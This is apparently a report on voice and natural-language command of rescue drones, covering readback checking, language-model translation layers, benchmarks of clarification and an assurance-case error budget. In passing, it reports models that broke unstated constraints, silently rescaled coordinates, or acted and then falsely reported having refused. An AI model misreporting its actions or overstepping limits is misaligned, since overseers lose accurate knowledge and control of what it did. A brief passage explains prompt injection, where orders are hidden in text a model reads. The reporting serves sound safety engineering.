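Software can compare a pilot's spoken readback with the controller's instruction and warn the controller when they don't match. This is harder than comparing words, because a correct readback may use different ones. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, the controller gives a frequency as "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" and the pilot correctly reads it back as "one eighteen seven".

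*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke et al., 2021) describes a readback checker built by the European project HAAWAII. The software transcribes each side's speech, converts the text into standard commands and compares them. It detected 81% of the readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. In trials with six controllers, who made difficult errors on purpose, it detected 80%, and 11% of its alarms were false. The project had aimed for more than 50% detection and less than 10% false alarms.

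The share of alarms that are false could be much higher in normal work than in a trial, because real errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct readbacks. In a trial with 1,000 readbacks, half of them wrong, it would give 400 true alarms and 5 false ones. If only 2% were wrong, as in everyday traffic, it would give 16 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 38% of the alarms would be false. Helmke and colleagues warn that controllers would probably start to ignore a checker that distracted them too often.

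Researchers have since turned to language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a small classifier that suggests an answer first. Using written transcripts of Chinese air traffic, the system correctly sorted 91% of 1,140 exchanges into five classes, including correct, incorrect and incomplete readbacks, compared with 87% for the classifier alone. A faster version took 3.17 seconds per exchange and was 88% accurate. That may be quick enough to warn a controller before the aircraft responds, but turning speech into text would add time.

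Deng and colleagues also report that the system corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks. This figure is hard to interpret because the test set contained 268 incorrect readbacks, but the results list 284, of which the system supposedly corrected 269. To correct a readback, the software simply takes the controller's instruction and moves the aircraft's call sign to the end. The researchers made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones, and they haven't yet tried the system in live operations.

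*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can also judge how dangerous an error is. The test used 1,000 constructed readbacks, 700 of them wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have been right 70% of the time. Six models given only a description of the task scored 71% to 79%. One of them, GPT-4o mini, underrated the danger in 46% of cases. Three small models scored 93% to 95% after training on similar examples. The strongest current models weren't tested and might need less help.

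The models were persistently weak at noticing missing conditions. They were better at noticing a wrong altitude than at noticing that "climb to FL350 after RIVER" had become "climb to FL350", which sends the aircraft up too early. A checker with this weakness might also approve "hold north of the river" when its "until" clause is missing.

Speech adds further errors. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a model that takes in audio directly and got 16.7% of words wrong on recordings of real traffic. In a separate test on 56 samples, it extracted every call sign, command and value correctly in only 21. Chung blames much of this on inconsistent labels in the test data, and some examples support that, including one where the model lost credit for leaving "at" out of a wind speed. Chung offers only case studies as evidence that the system can detect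 readback errors, and gives no detection rate. Chung also cites an earlier comparison in which people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%.

### When the receiver is a machine

A pilot who reads back a heading must at least have remembered it, but a drone can play back a perfect recording of an order that its software has completely misunderstood. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues point out in *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain* that even a perfect transcript does not prove understanding, and is useless for detecting readback errors if the software gets the meaning wrong.

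The Icelandic recordings show how often this can happen. Helmke and Ondřej's team gave their software transcripts made by people, and it still extracted only 94% of the controllers' commands and 88% of the pilots'. One controller told an aircraft to resume normal speed "on conversion", meaning when it switched from one way of measuring speed to another, which could be twenty minutes later. The software ignored those two words and treated the order as immediate. An echo would have included "on conversion" and sounded correct, whereas a restatement of the software's interpretation would have been "resume normal speed now", and the controller could have objected.

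Drone designers should therefore produce the reply from the formal command, never from the transcript. The tablet can also compare its copy of the command with the one the drone sends back, bit by bit, without the coordinator's help. This would catch corruption on the radio link but not a misunderstanding, because both copies would contain the same wrong command. The coordinator would still have to catch misunderstandings, because only the coordinator knows what the order was for.

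Automatic checkers have the same limitation. A checker that compares the coordinator's speech with the drone's reply can detect a lost "until" if it uses a different speech recogniser from the drone. With the same recogniser, both will probably get the same words wrong, and the checker will find no discrepancy.

### Delay and habitual approval

Confirmation takes radio time and delays the action. In the US recordings, controllers and pilots exchanged about ten messages per aircraft in a total of 28 seconds, which left little room for repetition. Bolton also notes that the protocols which withstand more errors need more messages. If an order takes four seconds to say, a spoken readback and a "yes" can easily double that. A map preview keeps the radio free, but the coordinator has to look at it.

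Coordinators may also stop checking readbacks. If 2% of readbacks are wrong, a coordinator approves 49 correct ones for every one that needs correcting, and may start pressing "yes" automatically. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens with commands to machines. The closest evidence concerns warnings. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), false alarms erode confidence in a safety monitor, and pilots came to trust a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground only because it rarely intervened unnecessarily. Approval requests differ from alarms, but most of them are also unnecessary, because the readback is correct.

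A drone team could measure habitual approval in a simulator by having the software deliberately misreport a few orders in its readbacks and counting how many of these the coordinators approve. One group of coordinators could confirm every order and another only the dangerous ones. If the first group approves a larger share of the wrong readbacks, the team will know that coordinators catch errors more reliably when they are asked less often.

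### When to ask

A simple calculation can help the team decide which orders need confirmation. Let *p* be the probability that the software has misunderstood the order, *d* the probability that the coordinator would notice this in the readback, *L* the loss if nobody notices, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the software misinterprets 2% of orders, coordinators notice 90% of the mistakes when asked to confirm, and asking takes 4 seconds. Wrongly sending a drone back to base wastes 10 minutes, so confirming that order saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 600, or 10.8 seconds, which is more than the time spent asking. A wrong photograph takes only 20 seconds to redo, so confirming an order to take one saves less than half a second. But if unnecessary questions about photographs get coordinators into the habit of confirming without checking, and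 they then notice only 30% of mistakes, confirming a return to base saves just 3.6 seconds, which is less than the time spent asking.

Seconds are a poor measure of a mistake when people could get hurt, so the team also needs experts to judge which mistakes are serious. Chang and colleagues surveyed 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India and turned their ratings into weights. Call signs, runways and altitudes got 1.0, headings 0.8, conditions 0.5, and speeds and frequencies 0.4. A drone team shouldn't copy these weights. Losing the condition from the "hold" order could leave Drone 2 waiting until its battery runs low, so coordinators might well give conditions a higher weight.

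The software shouldn't base its decision only on how confident it is, since it may be sure of a wrong interpretation. If it knows that it is unsure, a clarifying question may be better than reading back a guess. Otherwise, the rules could depend on the order:

| Kind of order | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and easy to reverse | "Stop" | Obeys at once and then reports |
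| Cheap to get wrong | "Drone 2, photograph the bank" | Obeys and displays its interpretation without waiting |
| Costly to get wrong, but not urgent | "Drone 3, return to base" | Shows a preview and waits for approval |
| Costly to get wrong and urgent | "Drone 2, cross now" | Holds position if that is safe, and asks for a one-word confirmation |

The designers also have to decide what happens if the coordinator doesn't answer. In the US recordings, pilots didn't acknowledge 160 of 4,261 messages, so silence is too common to count as approval. A drone that is waiting to return to base could keep searching and ask again, as long as its battery rule stays active.

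## Free speech translated by language models

A rescue service can let its coordinators speak however they like and have software turn their words into formal commands. This software, called a translation layer, now usually contains a language model. In the arrangement most common in research, the model produces a formal command or plan, and a fixed program checks it before any machine acts.

The designed language then becomes an intermediate step between the operator's speech and the machine. Operators don't have to learn its grammar, although they still encounter it whenever the software restates an order. Engineers can check the language for ambiguity and model-check its commands as before. But they also need evidence about the new step from speech to command, for which they have no written definition to compare the software with.

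Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan describe a simple version for three drones in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*. When an operator types "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", GPT-4o returns two function calls, one to send the yellow drone home and one to give its waypoints to the blue drone. It can also return a request for clarification. Two of four live flights worked from start to finish, except that a pilot had to take over after one drone missed its last waypoint in the wind. On the other two, the model supervising the mission did not take control from the pilots and reported that safety conditions were unmet, possibly because of a wrong altitude reading.

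### CommandSwarm, stage by stage

Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, put more checks around the model. Their system turns commands into behaviour trees for a simulated swarm. A behaviour tree is a plan built from branches of two main kinds. In a sequence, the robot carries out each step in turn and stops if one fails. In a fallback, it tries alternatives until one works. A command passes through five stages:

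1. A translation model turns speech or text into a single English command.
2. A safety classifier, which is a second model, rejects the command if it is unsafe or has nothing to do with the swarm's job.
3. The software writes a prompt containing the English command, the complete list of permitted actions and conditions, and the required format.
4. A language model arranges permitted actions into a behaviour tree. If the user wants the robots to wander until they detect a target, then go up to it and turn red to signal success, the model has to put three actions and a condition in the right order.
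5. A parser, which is an ordinary program, checks the format and looks up every action and condition on the list. If it finds anything else, the swarm does nothing.

The language model therefore just proposes a plan, and the swarm can run it only if the parser accepts it. But the later stages all work from the English version of the command, so they can't detect when the first stage has dropped an "until". The first stage also takes about 4 seconds per spoken command, while the software in the earlier example of two drones 20 seconds from collision had 3 seconds for everything.

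Majeed and Majid screened eleven small open models on five scenarios and tested the best three on 50 further commands. They then trained one of the three, Falcon3, on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. They measured how many trees the parser accepted and how closely each tree resembled a reference tree. Their measure of resemblance was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short word sequences that two texts share.

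| Examples in the prompt | Accepted before training | Accepted after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0.267 | 0.663 |
| One | 86% | 92% | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| Two | 94% | 98% | 0.761 | 0.777 |

Training clearly taught the model the format, but neither measure shows how often the swarm would have done what the user asked. A tree that sends the swarm to the wrong target might differ from the reference by one word and still score close to 1. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that parser acceptance doesn't establish correct meaning, and they leave it to future work to run the trees and score the outcome. They also didn't test the safety classifier separately.

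### Adding temporal logic

Besides parsing a plan to check its form, engineers can check its order of events. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the mission's goals and rules in linear temporal logic. A program converts the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states that shows which orders of tasks the rules allow. A language model then breaks each task into steps, such as fetching water and spraying it, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. During the mission, a monitor tracks progress through the automaton and detects when no remaining path leads to success.

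The team tested the system in a simulated chemical plant with 40 robots, fires, leaks and injured people. It completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best rival system. In a study with 18 volunteers, it cut the average number of times people had to step in from 3.49 to 0.79. The paper's abstract also reports a 49% reduction in physiological stress, but according to the results, stress fell by 11% and the 49% reduction was in the volunteers' ratings of their workload.

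The logic covers less than these results might suggest. Many of the rules say that a certain response must eventually follow a certain event. They set no deadline, so only the scheduler keeps the response from coming too late. The rules also concern the order of tasks more than the choice of steps. A plan to spray water on an electrical fire could obey a rule that puts casualties before fires. The operator is meant to catch such mistakes. When Chen and colleagues removed human checking, the quality of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Human checking may therefore account for part of the system's lead over competing systems.

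### A valid command with the wrong meaning

Suppose the coordinator says, "Two, hang back north of the river till One's come past you, then get on with your search." A correct translation might be:

`Drone2: hold(north_of_river) until passed(Drone1, Drone2) then resume`

The model could also produce any of these:

| Translation | What Drone 2 would do |
|---|---|
| `Drone2: hold(north_of_river) until reached(Drone1, north_bank) then resume` | Fly south while Drone 1 is still coming towards it |
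| `Drone2: hold(south_of_river) until passed(Drone1, Drone2) then resume` | Cross the river into Drone 1's path |
| `Drone2: hold(north_of_river) until recalled` | Wait until someone remembers it or its battery runs low |

All three translations pass every syntax check because the drones exist, the places are on the map, and each "hold" has the ending that the grammar requires. A model checker with a rule that keeps the drones apart should reject the first two. It would accept the third, which leaves half the valley unsearched, because safety rules don't catch translations that are wrong but harmless.

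*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns one sentence into a mission for several drones. In a prototype, language models wrote the code that sent out the drones, and one model rescaled the coordinates without any warning. The code ran, but every route was in the wrong place. The team then moved all the geometry into a fixed program that the model can call but not change. In simulation, the finished system found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 missions. In five of the eleven failures, the plan was valid but had no waypoint near the incident. The operator's request was one fixed sentence for each type of incident, so the simulations didn't test how the system handles different wordings.

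Helping a language model with syntax can improve the validity of its translations more than their accuracy. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes software that helps small models write temporal logic, partly by blocking invalid symbols as the model writes. With its help, the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B rose from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7% to 39%. Most of the wrong formulas had been invalid, so a parser would have rejected them, but with the software more than half of all the formulas were valid and wrong.

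### Freestone's argument and the case for plain language

Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, argues that the problem is natural language rather than the models. It compares forms of communication by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are and how much context the receiver needs. Programming languages allow complex commands with hardly any ambiguity, and programmers have to spell out everything the machine needs. Natural language also allows complex commands, but it leaves the listener to work out much of what the speaker means. Freestone attributes this to its evolution among people who were partly allies and partly rivals, and who did not always benefit from being fully explicit.

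Armies have tried to control natural language with fixed vocabularies, standard order formats and readback, but orders still go wrong. According to Freestone, putting a language model between the user and the machine doesn't help, because the model must at some point turn an ambiguous request into an explicit one. The paper's central claim is that "the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not". Its example is a request to book a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The software has to decide which Wednesday and how close to 7, and the request doesn't specify either.

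Freestone adds a security problem. A programming language separates instructions from data, but a language model receives both as text, so someone could hide an order in a document or message the model reads. This attack is known as prompt injection. The paper recommends that the army limit language models to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation, forbid them from issuing orders, and require a person to approve any action they take in the outside world. Where soldiers use them, it recommends structured prompts and back-briefing, in which the system paraphrases the order so the user can correct it.

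The US orchestrator programme is based on the opposite view. Donovan directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, a partner in the programme, and wants software that lets people "work the way they already command". Strachan's reason is that as fleets grow, human attention runs out before data does. A commander who has to translate every thought into code can't direct forty vehicles. But one of the programme's own sample orders, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure", illustrates Freestone's point. If the vessel's radar reaches 25 kilometres, the drone can't follow both instructions, and the order doesn't specify which takes priority.

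### What current models can and can't do

On translation itself, the models have improved a great deal. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, ran three tests and counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator |
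|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to visit places and carry objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Formulas with unfamiliar nested structures | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

One translator is small enough to run on a robot without a network connection. It answers a set of questions about the user's command, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a fixed program builds the formula from the answers. This method can't produce an invalid formula, so any error it makes is a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

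These scores weaken one part of Freestone's case. Without a model, a person has to write the formal command, and in the study by Greenman and colleagues, researchers who knew temporal logic got 28% of their formulas wrong. The tasks were different, but it is no longer safe to assume that a trained person would translate better than a model. Software can also supply some of the context that Freestone says is missing. For instance, Ludwig and colleagues put each drone's state and the conversation so far into every prompt.

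But each order in these tests had one correct formula, so the tests measure how well a model translates an order whose meaning is already settled. Freestone expects models to improve at this. Orders that leave something out are harder, and for these the evidence favours Freestone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave five models 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. With complete instructions, the models succeeded 76.5% of the time. When the instructions left out the constraints, the models finished the task 77.5% of the time, but broke a constraint every time they did.

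It is fair to mark a model down for breaking a rule nobody told it, because users don't state every limit they expect it to respect. The coordinator also expects Drone 2 to keep enough battery to fly home but doesn't mention it. A model that completes such orders without asking will look competent until one of the unstated limits matters.

Freestone is right that no translator can recover information that is in neither the words nor the context, but that doesn't mean operators must give up plain language. Donovan's list of effects, constraints, timing and priorities could serve as a form with four fields. The coordinator speaks freely, the model fills in the form, and a fixed program prompts the coordinator for any field left empty. The order then has the structure Freestone recommends without the coordinator having to learn it. For this to work, the software has to detect when information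 is missing.

### How a translator can detect doubt

One method is to have the model translate the same order several times, with some randomness, and compare the translations. Suppose that in seven of ten translations Drone 2 waits until Drone 1 has passed it, and in three it waits only until Drone 1 reaches the north bank. The software can detect from this disagreement that the order has at least two plausible readings.

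The software should compare what the translations make the drone do rather than how they are written. Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. For example, "strong until" and "weak until" are equivalent when the battery rule ends the wait anyway. Schön and colleagues used Spot, a program that decides whether two temporal formulas are equivalent. For commands that don't have a formula, the software could run both translations in a simulator, though a few simulated flights might not reveal a difference.

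Sampling can miss a reading that the model rarely produces. If it produces one with probability *q*, the chance that this reading appears at least once in *k* independent samples is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A translation that the model produces with a probability *q* of 10% would appear at least once in ten samples 65% of the time, and in thirty samples 96% of the time. More samples take more time or computing power. If the model always makes the same mistake, all thirty translations will agree and the software will not detect the error.

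The seven-to-three split doesn't mean that the first reading is right 70% of the time either. To find out how far to trust such shares, engineers can calibrate them on real orders, using a method called conformal prediction:

1. Collect 199 orders and have the coordinators who gave them confirm the intended meaning of each.
2. Sample translations of every order and note what share had the intended meaning.
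3. Put the 199 shares in order and take the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For each new order, keep every reading with a share of at least 15%.

If the new order comes from the same mix as the 199, the kept readings will include the right one at least 95% of the time. This is because the new order's share is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 200, and it misses the threshold only if it is among the lowest ten. If one reading remains, the software can go ahead under its usual rules for confirmation, but if two remain, it should ask the user which one is right.

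The 95% guarantee is an average over all orders, so the method could interpret nearly every order to take a photograph correctly and still get a third of emergency landings wrong. Engineers can calibrate dangerous commands separately, but they need enough examples of each. The guarantee also no longer holds when the operators, the vocabulary or the model change. If the model fails to produce the right reading at all for more than 5% of orders, the threshold falls to zero and the method has to keep every possible command, which shows that the translator isn't good enough.

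Uncalibrated scores can mislead operators. Eumi and colleagues designed SwarmChat to offer the operator four candidate commands, each with a similarity score. The score depends on how many words the candidate shares with the operator's keywords, rescaled to between 0.6 and 1. A candidate that shares no words therefore starts at 0.6, which an operator could easily take for a 60% chance of being right.

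Once the software has two readings, it can find a situation in which they differ, as in Roy and Huang's method, and ask the coordinator about it. For example, it could ask, "Drone 1 has reached the north bank but hasn't passed Drone 2. Should Drone 2 keep waiting?" The coordinator can answer that in one word, whereas "Please clarify your order" would probably get the same order again.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to ask clarifying questions either asked about everything or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, which teaches the model how to ask. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*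 (2026), asking users to resolve ambiguities reduces errors of meaning but doesn't eliminate them.

### Do models ask when they should?

Recent tests suggest that models often don't ask for clarification, even when they can tell that a request is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it directly when asked to answer. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. A map and a list of drone positions might have the same effect on a translation layer, since they make it easier to produce a plausible command.

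Models also differ widely in how often they ask the user for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, by which point a drone would already be well into its flight.

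A model could reach a 100% question rate by questioning every order, so a high rate isn't a good sign in itself. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on 263 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one detail. The model should act in one task and refuse or ask in the other, for instance because a necessary detail is missing or two instructions conflict. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always asks scores zero.

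The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59.1% of those that didn't. They were no more careful when the action would change something than when they only had to write a report. In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have held back, they acted and then reported that they had refused. A coordinator who received such a report from a drone would be wrong about the drone's location.

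Progress on this skill has been slower than on translation. GPT-5, from August 2025, got 49.6% of the pairs right, and the later GPT-5.5 got 52.5%. The strongest models released in the months after Liu and colleagues published in July 2026 may do better. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, which included some newer models, how often models asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. When instructions were unclear, models asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in about 10% with the other three.

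All these tests used computer tasks or written questions, not orders to robots. Still, designers shouldn't let the model decide when to ask for clarification. A fixed program can require a value for every field that matters and require the model to mark which words of the order each value came from. If the model fills in "until recalled" but can't mark any words that mean this, the program asks the coordinator.

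### Testing a translation layer

Testers can't check a translation layer by reading its rules, so they have to try it on many orders whose meaning they know. Three kinds of test order find different faults:

| Kind | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "Drone 2, hold north of the river until Drone 1 passes you" and "Two, stay up north till One's gone by you" | The same behaviour |
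| Minimal pairs | "… until Drone 1 passes you" and "… until Drone 1 passes the river" | Different behaviour, and the right one in each case |
| Impossible commands | "… until Drone 7 passes you", when the service has three drones | No action, and a question that names the problem |

Paraphrases show whether the result depends on the wording. One of the tests by Schön and colleagues has eight wordings for each of 249 formulas. Testers should report how many commands the translator gets right in every wording, as well as its average accuracy across wordings. If the translator gets each wording right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all eight right for only 66% of commands. Real errors tend to cluster on certain commands, and those are the ones to rename or redesign.

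The source of the paraphrases matters too. A language model wrote the rover commands that Claude Opus 5.5 translated with 97.2% accuracy, and Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce. A rescue service can collect instructions from its own coordinators by showing them a situation on a map, with no words to copy, and recording what they say. It should make some of the recordings under time pressure and keep the half-finished sentences.

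Minimal pairs show whether the translator responds to the words that matter. A translator that ignores everything after "until" could still do well on paraphrases, since it would treat all the wordings alike. Good pairs change one small thing with large consequences, such as "before" and "after", "all" and "any", or the number of the drone. As in the test by Liu and colleagues, a translator should get credit only if it gets both commands in a pair right. Each impossible command should also be paired with a possible one, since otherwise a translator that rejected every order would look very safe. Some commands should be impossible only because of the situation, such as an order to wait for Drone 1 after it has landed.

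Testers can also start with formulas and put them into English. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a program that generates formulas, discards duplicates and any that are trivial or impossible to satisfy, and translates the rest with templates. This gives any number of test orders with known answers. But the English is stiff, and the templates can hide problems that a test should find. One template turns strong until into "holds until", which many of the students in the study by Greenman and colleagues would have understood as weak until. People therefore need to check a sample of the sentences.

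To locate faults, testers can score the output in steps, as *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) does. They check whether the formula is valid, whether anything could satisfy it, whether anything could violate it, and whether it means the same as the intended one. A formula that no flight could violate is useless as an order, but a parser would accept it. Testers should also count critical confusions separately, as in a comprehension test. At an error rate of 2.8%, a service that gives 200 orders a year would have five or six wrong translations, and how serious they were would depend on whether they concerned photographs or river crossings.

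### Why a model update requires retesting

A new version of a language model can change the translation of any order, and nobody can tell from its description which orders are affected. With a grammar, engineers can work out which commands a rule change affects. A model's average accuracy can also rise while some translations get worse. Suppose the old version translates 970 of 1,000 test orders correctly and the new one 980. The new version might have fixed 25 errors and introduced 15, including a wrong translation of "hold". Testers should therefore compare the two versions order by order and examine every order that only the old version translated correctly.

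An update can also improve one skill and damage another. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Testing only possible commands would have shown the improvement in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models but not the decline.

The same applies to the software around the model. When Huang and colleagues replaced one harness with another, the average success rate on unclear tasks rose by 8.6 percentage points for one model and fell by 8.1 for another. Even a few sentences in the prompt can matter. Ludwig and colleagues' drones refused the handover on two flights, then accepted it on the next after the team changed the safety instructions. The change helped, but a similar change could just as easily have made the model accept a handover it should have refused.

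Retesting takes little effort once the tests exist. Ludwig and colleagues replay prompts from earlier missions without flying anything and use a second language model to check the answers. For formal commands, an equivalence checker is better, because a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If the supplier hosts the model, the service also needs a contract that fixes the version, because otherwise the model could change without anyone at the service knowing to retest it. The calibration also has to be redone, because a 15% threshold set for the old model may let through far too much or far too little with the new one.

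## Combining the evidence into an assurance case

A rescue service considering the drone language may have a proof about the grammar, a confusion matrix, comprehension scores and records of test flights. Each result covers one part of the process that turns the coordinator's purpose into the drone's flight path. The service has to combine them to decide whether the language is fit for use.

The usual way to combine the evidence is in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), the practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and has since spread to railways, aviation, medicine and defence. The US Department of Defense's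 *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists assurance cases as a best practice for testing autonomous military systems.

### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which the team divides into sub-claims until each is specific enough to test. Evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. The team also lists its assumptions, which the case relies on without proving.

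Hawkins's example is an insulin pump. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and separate notes specify its terms. One identifies the exact pump design, another defines "routine use" by reference to the treatment guidelines, and a third defines "adequately safe" to mean that every hazard has been reduced as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins then makes one sub-claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

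Hawkins recommends keeping this argument about risk separate from the argument for trusting the evidence. For the drones, the finding that listeners confused "hold" with "home" twice in 1,000 trials belongs in the risk argument. The fact that the recordings included rotor noise belongs in the argument for trusting that finding. Mixing the two makes the main argument hard to find.

### A case for the drone language

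The service's top claim could be:

"Coordinators who have passed the course can direct up to three drones with version 1 of the language, in daylight searches of the valley with wind below 30 knots. At most 1 order in 1,000 will lead to a dangerous action that the coordinator didn't intend."

Each limit on the claim matches the conditions of the tests. If nobody tested the language at night, the claim can't cover night searches. The case also assumes that the map is up to date and that collision avoidance stays switched on.

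The team can then make one sub-claim for each point where an order can go wrong:

| Point | Sub-claim | Suitable evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Coordinators choose orders that express what they want | Production tests in a simulator, with and without time pressure | The instructions hinted at the right order |
| Reception | The software receives the words the coordinator spoke | Confusion matrix recorded in realistic noise, and a search of the readback procedure like Bolton's | The supplier has changed the recogniser since the test |
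| Parsing | The software gives each order the structure that the grammar requires | Proof that the grammar is unambiguous, and tests of the parser on generated orders | The engineers checked a simpler grammar than the one in use |
| Formal meaning | Each definition matches what coordinators expect | Comprehension tests, including unexpected situations | The testers asked only about normal crossings |
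| Execution | The drone does what the formal command requires | Model checking, simulation and test flights | The model assumed that no message gets lost |

If a language model translates free-form speech, a proof about the grammar isn't enough to support the third sub-claim. The team also needs to test the model with the paraphrases, minimal pairs and impossible commands described earlier.

The five sub-claims are useful for locating faults, but a team that uses only them might overlook a kind of harm. It should also list the hazards, following Hawkins's method. For this service, they include a collision, a drone lost to an empty battery, and ground left unsearched because a drone is still waiting. For each hazard, the team can ask how a fault at each of the five points might cause it. It should do the same for the drone's reports.

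### An error budget

The top claim includes a number, so the team has to estimate how often orders go wrong overall. It can do this with an error budget, which lists how often each kind of error occurs and what share the checks catch.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose coordinators choose the wrong words in 1% of orders, the software misrecognises 2% of orders, and in 0.5% the formal meaning differs from what the coordinator expects. To keep the example short, we assume there are no parsing or execution errors.

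If the drone echoes the words of each order, coordinators catch 90% of the misrecognitions but only 20% of the other errors, because the echo repeats the words they meant to say. The share of orders that remain wrong is:

1% × 0.8 + 2% × 0.1 + 0.5% × 0.8 = 1.4%

Suppose the drone instead shows a preview of its flight, and coordinators catch 70% of wording errors, 90% of misrecognitions and 60% of mismatches in meaning.

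| Error | Before any check | Left after an echo | Left after a preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong wording | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Misrecognition | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Mismatch of formal meaning | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Total | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The preview leaves half as many errors as the echo, although it catches no more misrecognitions. If one in ten of the remaining errors is dangerous, the echo leaves 1.4 dangerous errors per 1,000 orders, which is over the limit in the top claim, and the preview leaves 0.7, which is under it.

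The budget can also help the service decide what to improve. If the service keeps the echo, buying microphones that halve misrecognition would reduce the total by only 0.1 percentage points. Halving the wording errors, perhaps through better training, would reduce it by 0.4 points.

### Why dependent errors break the sum

Adding the three error rates is safe in itself, because counting an order with two errors twice can only overstate the share of faulty orders. The true share is at most 3.5%, and would be about 3.47% if the errors were independent.

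The trouble comes from multiplying an average error rate by an average catch rate. The same noise and stress that make the software mishear an order can also keep the coordinator from noticing. Suppose one order in ten is an emergency:

| | Share of orders | Misrecognised | Caught when misrecognised | Misrecognised and missed, as a share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 1% | 95% | 0.045% |
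| Emergency | 10% | 11% | 45% | 0.605% |
| All orders | 100% | 2% | 90% | 0.65% |

The team would measure the 90% in the last row if it planted wrong readbacks at random across all orders. The averages are the same as before, but the share of orders that are misrecognised and missed by coordinators rises from 0.2% to 0.65%. With the preview, the total rises from 0.7% to 1.15%, and the language no longer meets the limit of one dangerous error per 1,000 orders. In emergencies, about 6% of orders would be misrecognised and missed, so the team should work out a separate error budget for them.

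Adding a second check may also help less than expected, because the same coordinator performs both. If the echo and the preview were independent, using both would leave 0.42% of orders wrong. But a coordinator who is too busy to look at the map properly may not listen properly either. If the echo caught nothing that the preview had missed, the share of wrong orders would stay at 0.7%.

The rates are estimates, so the budget should also include their upper limits. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1%, twice the 0.5% assumed here for mismatches of meaning.

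### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense warns in its September 2025 guidebook that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Current tests tend to use one-off cases that don't treat people and machines as partners, and traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters.

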